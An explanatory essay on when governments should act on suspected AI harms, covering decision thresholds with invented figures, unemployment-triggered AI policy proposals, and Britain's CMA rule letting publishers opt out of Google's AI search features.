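In an example with invented figures, a government suspects that AI answers are weakening local newspapers and expects to know for certain in two years. If the harm is real, it costs the public £25 million a year. A measure that would prevent it costs £5 million a year. Acting now instead of waiting avoids a net loss of £40 million over the two years if the harm is real, and wastes £10 million if it isn't. Acting is therefore worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 10/(10 + 40), or 20 percent. A government that puts the probability at 30 percent should act, because the expected saving is £12 million (0.3 × 40) and the expected waste is £7 million (0.7 × 10).

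| Situation | *L* (£ million) | *C* (£ million) | Act if *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Newspapers that close never reopen, which costs another £50 million later | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| The measure costs £1 million a year instead of £5 million | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| The government needs another five years to repeal the measure | 40 | 35 | 47% |

In this example, the threshold for acting is half as high if the damage is irreversible, and lower still if the measure is cheap. Acting requires much stronger evidence if the measure is hard to undo.

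A low threshold also makes disagreement about the probability less important. If publishers put it at 80 percent and a search company at 10 percent, they would disagree about the £5 million measure, but by this rule both should accept the £1 million one. The government should also expect to be wrong often. If it acted on many separate suspicions that each had a 4 percent chance of being right, it would pay for an average of 24 useless measures, at £2 million each, for every one that saved £48 million.

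The rule doesn't make the inputs easier to estimate, and the company that pays for a measure is usually not the one that benefits. Whoever chooses the figures largely determines the answer, so accountability and public engagement matter here. Genus and Stirling review Collingridge's work with both in mind in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

People who would lose from a measure have a strong reason to dispute the evidence when the decision is made. It can help to agree on a threshold for acting before anyone knows when it will apply.

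The best-known model is the Sahm rule, which the former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm devised to detect recessions. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Sahm wanted to send out stimulus payments automatically and as early as possible.

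The rule is simple and can be tested against past recessions. Even so, Fortune (2025) reported that unemployment reached the threshold in mid-2024 and no recession followed, and gave some of the credit to the Federal Reserve's interest-rate cuts. If policymakers respond to worsening figures, a correct warning can look like a false alarm afterwards.

Several American proposals would tie AI policy to unemployment in a similar way:

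- Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework with tiers. At about 5 percent unemployment it recommends measures such as wage insurance and training grants. At about 10 percent it recommends longer unemployment benefits, and would support regulation to manage how quickly firms displace workers.
- Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill that would start an "automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two consecutive quarters, according to Kumaresan (2026), in *AI Tax Coming?*.
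- A House bill from August 2026 would tax AI companies on the value of the tokens (small units of text) that their models process, or on their AI revenue, whichever raises more. The rates would start at 2 and 3 percent and rise once unemployment passed 5 percent, as Allwork.Space's *U.S. Lawmakers Propose An AI Tax That Automatically Rises With Unemployment* (2026) describes.

These triggers could easily miss the harm to young workers. In the payroll study, the decline among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs amounts to about half a percent of total employment over three and a half years. Even if all those missing workers had been unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.13 percentage points a year, roughly a quarter of what the Sahm rule requires. Many took other jobs or stayed in education, so the actual rise would have been smaller.

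A trigger based on young people's employment in exposed jobs would be more sensitive, but also less stable. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their occupation data, one estimate of the decline within firms fell from 11 percent to 5 percent. A law with a threshold of 10 percent would have taken effect under the first estimate but not the second. Anyone who sets such a threshold also needs to specify the data source and method.

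Whether the trigger must identify AI as the cause depends on which policy it activates. Someone who loses a job in an ordinary recession needs income as much as someone replaced by AI, so the cause hardly matters for unemployment benefits. It matters much more for a tax on AI companies, which the House bill would raise even in a recession unrelated to AI.

Some measures also work too slowly to wait for any trigger. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for every American, partly funded with shares in AI companies, which it notes must start before disruption is visible because the savings need years to grow. The framework would directly affect Anthropic's own business, so its choice of thresholds deserves some scepticism. A great deal of damage would already have happened by the time unemployment reached 10 percent.

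Extending existing benefits may not reach the right people either. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that the American system is designed for temporary job losses, not for lasting changes in the kinds of work available. A graduate who never got a first job usually can't claim benefits. Anthropic's second tier includes monthly payments for such people.

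A threshold also gives people a reason to influence the figure. The national unemployment rate is fairly hard to manipulate because it comes from a household survey that no employer controls. A count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI would be much easier to manipulate, as the empty checkboxes on New York's layoff notices suggest. The House bill also taxes certain transactions between affiliated companies, apparently to prevent one kind of avoidance.

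Politicians can also change the threshold or ignore it. The United States has had an automatic extension of unemployment benefits since 1970, but Anthropic notes that the program's triggers can respond late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly passed emergency extensions in addition. The pressure there was to help sooner, whereas a tax or a restriction on a product would more likely bring pressure to delay. Critics of automatic stimulus object to giving up this discretion, and AEI complains that automatic stimulus would make expensive benefits permanent policy where Congress used to pass temporary laws. An expiry date or a duty to publish reasons for departing from the threshold would each answer some of that objection.

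### Britain's rule for Google search

Britain has already acted on AI answers without waiting for evidence about newsrooms. Under a 2024 law, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" if the company has substantial and entrenched market power in an important digital activity. The CMA can then impose specific rules on that company, called conduct requirements.

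| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| August 2024 | AI Overviews reach Britain |
| October 10, 2025 | The CMA gives Google strategic market status in search |
| January 28, 2026 | The CMA consults on a rule about publishers' content |
| June 3, 2026 | The CMA imposes the rule |
| Early December 2026 | Most of the duties take effect |
| Early March 2027 | Deadline for letting publishers opt out individual pages |

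The CMA's rule came 22 months after Google's AI Overviews reached Britain. The American case over Google's ad technology took twice as long to go from the government's lawsuit to a draft judgment. The CMA could move faster because it had less to prove. It had to show that the rule would be effective and proportionate, but it did not have to calculate any publisher's losses. The CMA also notes that strategic market status does not imply that a company has broken competition law.

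Publishers could already keep their text out of Overviews with a tag called "nosnippet," but the tag also removes the description under their ordinary search link. In research published in 2019, Google found that showing so little detail cut traffic to publishers by 45 percent, a loss few of them could withstand.

The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), requires Google to let publishers withhold a whole site, a section or a single page from its AI search features, and bars Google from ranking them lower in ordinary results for doing so. The opt-out covers training and grounding (looking up pages to base an answer on), but Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned. The rule applies to answers shown to users in Britain, wherever the publisher is based. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that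 Google plans to offer the controls worldwide.

Google must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach them. The CMA dropped a plan to have Google publish figures on how accurate its answers are. It thought this could put Google at a disadvantage, because rivals wouldn't have to publish theirs.

The data requirements may be the most useful part for anyone trying to detect harm. Google has to tell publishers how often their content appears in AI features and how often users click on it, separately from ordinary search. It also has to label visits that come from AI features, so publishers can check how long those readers stay and whether they subscribe. Publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA did not require them.

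These figures don't show how many readers would have come without an Overview. One publisher told the CMA that it wanted to test the effect of Overviews on traffic and subscriptions, and the page-level control will let publishers run small experiments. A newspaper could opt out a random half of its council reports and compare the search visits and new subscriptions from each half. This would measure what the paper gains or loses by taking part in Overviews, but not their whole effect.

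Google has to send the CMA a compliance report every six months in the first year, including data on how many publishers use the controls, and publish a summary or a non-confidential version. Several publishers asked for an independent audit at the start. The CMA decided against requiring one, but it can order an outside review later. The CMA also has a legal duty to keep checking whether the rule works and can change or revoke the rule, which makes it a good example of the reversible decisions Collingridge recommended.

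### The evidence behind the rule

The CMA used its legal powers to obtain evidence that outside researchers can't get. The January consultation version of its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that Google ran, much like Agarwal and Sen's. For searches that would trigger an Overview, showing it reduced clicks to publishers' sites. The regulator knew the result, but the published document omits the size of the fall, so publishers and the public still don't know how large it was.

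The CMA also collected data from 13 news and press publishers. Google, including its Discover feed, supplied 37 percent of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. This supports the claim that publishers can't realistically leave Google, but it doesn't show that AI answers have caused any newspaper to lose a reporter. To make that link, the CMA relied on earlier reports about how falling revenue affects journalism.

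The CMA roughly estimated the rule's direct costs at up to £40 million a year, mostly for building the new controls, and its benefits at £32 million to £111 million a year. Of the benefits, £6 million to £17 million is revenue for publishers, and the rest is the value readers get from web content. The benefit figures assume that the rule supports 0.2 percent of publishers' revenue and of the content people read, which is an illustration rather than an estimate of the rule's effect.

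Whether the controls are worthwhile depends heavily on these numbers. Suppose they either deliver the full benefit or do nothing. At a cost of £40 million and a benefit of £111 million, they are worthwhile if the chance of success is above 36 percent. With a benefit of £32 million, they are never worthwhile. If they cost only £10 million, the threshold is 9 percent for the larger benefit and 31 percent for the smaller one.

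The CMA expects the true cost to be well below £40 million, which is plausible because Google has announced that it was already developing similar controls. The benefits the CMA counts exclude the wider value of news to people who don't read it, which is the main loss in a place like Bell. Google argued that the benefits were overstated. The CMA's conclusion seems reasonable, but only if the opt-out is cheap.

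Many publishers wanted a stronger measure requiring Google to use separate crawlers for ordinary search and AI. Google estimated this would cost more than £150 million a year, which is above even the highest benefit figure. Publishers doubted the estimate because Google already runs several crawlers. The CMA replied that the other crawlers are far smaller, and chose the opt-out as a cheaper way to achieve about the same result.

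### Early results and the European case

Google began testing the opt-out with a limited number of British sites on the day of the decision. It was still testing in July, according to *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026). Tobitt also notes reports that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opt out. If so, that could test the rule, which is based partly on a power to stop Google from requiring or incentivising publishers to use its AI features alongside ordinary search.

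The European Commission has been investigating the same conduct under competition law since 2025, partly because publishers had no adequate way to keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) reports that the case also covers Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI, and suggests that the new opt-out may help Google answer the Commission's concerns. The Commission has to show that Google broke the law, which usually takes longer than imposing a rule like Britain's but can lead to a fine for past conduct.

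### Objections from both sides

Publishers mainly worry that opting out would hurt them too much. A site that opts out gets no visits from links inside AI features, as InternetUA explains, and an Overview written from its competitors' articles may still appear above its ordinary link. The CMA reassures users that opt-outs are unlikely to make Overviews much worse, because Google's index is so large that it can usually find a substitute. This inadvertently gives a reason to take the publishers' worry seriously, since a publisher that Google can easily replace has little power to demand payment.

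A local paper may be the only source for a council meeting, which would make it harder for Google to replace. But few people search for any one council meeting, so Google would lose little by not showing them an Overview. Publishers would have more power if they opted out together, though each would be tempted to stay in and collect the others' clicks.

The European Publishers Council welcomed the proposal but said its success would depend on whether publishers could use and enforce their choice in practice. In *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute said it expected that the proposed rules would not secure fair dealing. Both commented before the CMA strengthened the rule by extending it to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use.

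Google objected that the rule would restrict it more than its closest AI rivals and take resources away from new products. It also warned that page-level opt-outs would make search inconsistent for users. There is some evidence that the rule could make search worse for users. The CMA cites an internal Google experiment in which Overviews materially reduced how often people had to rephrase a search, a benefit that Agarwal and Sen's satisfaction survey could have missed. The CMA also accepts that a few extra seconds on each affected search could cost British users millions of pounds a year.

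Acting early can also block a useful product, as a rule against Craigslist would have done in 2000. The British rule carries less of that risk because it leaves Overviews in place and lets each publisher opt out. But it may do little for a small newspaper, whose advertising losses from Overviews are probably modest and whose other problems an opt-out can't fix.

The CMA says it will consider further measures "to ensure a fair exchange of value" if they are needed. It has listed what it will watch, including use of the controls, clicks, referrals and payment deals, but has not said what level of any of these would lead it to act. Use of the controls would be a poor trigger, because publishers who leave them alone might be content or might be afraid of losing readers. A better trigger would be the change in search visits to pages that publishers opt out, compared with similar pages that they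 leave in. The CMA could commit now to start work on payment terms if the opted-out pages lost more than, say, 10 percent of their search visits relative to the others.
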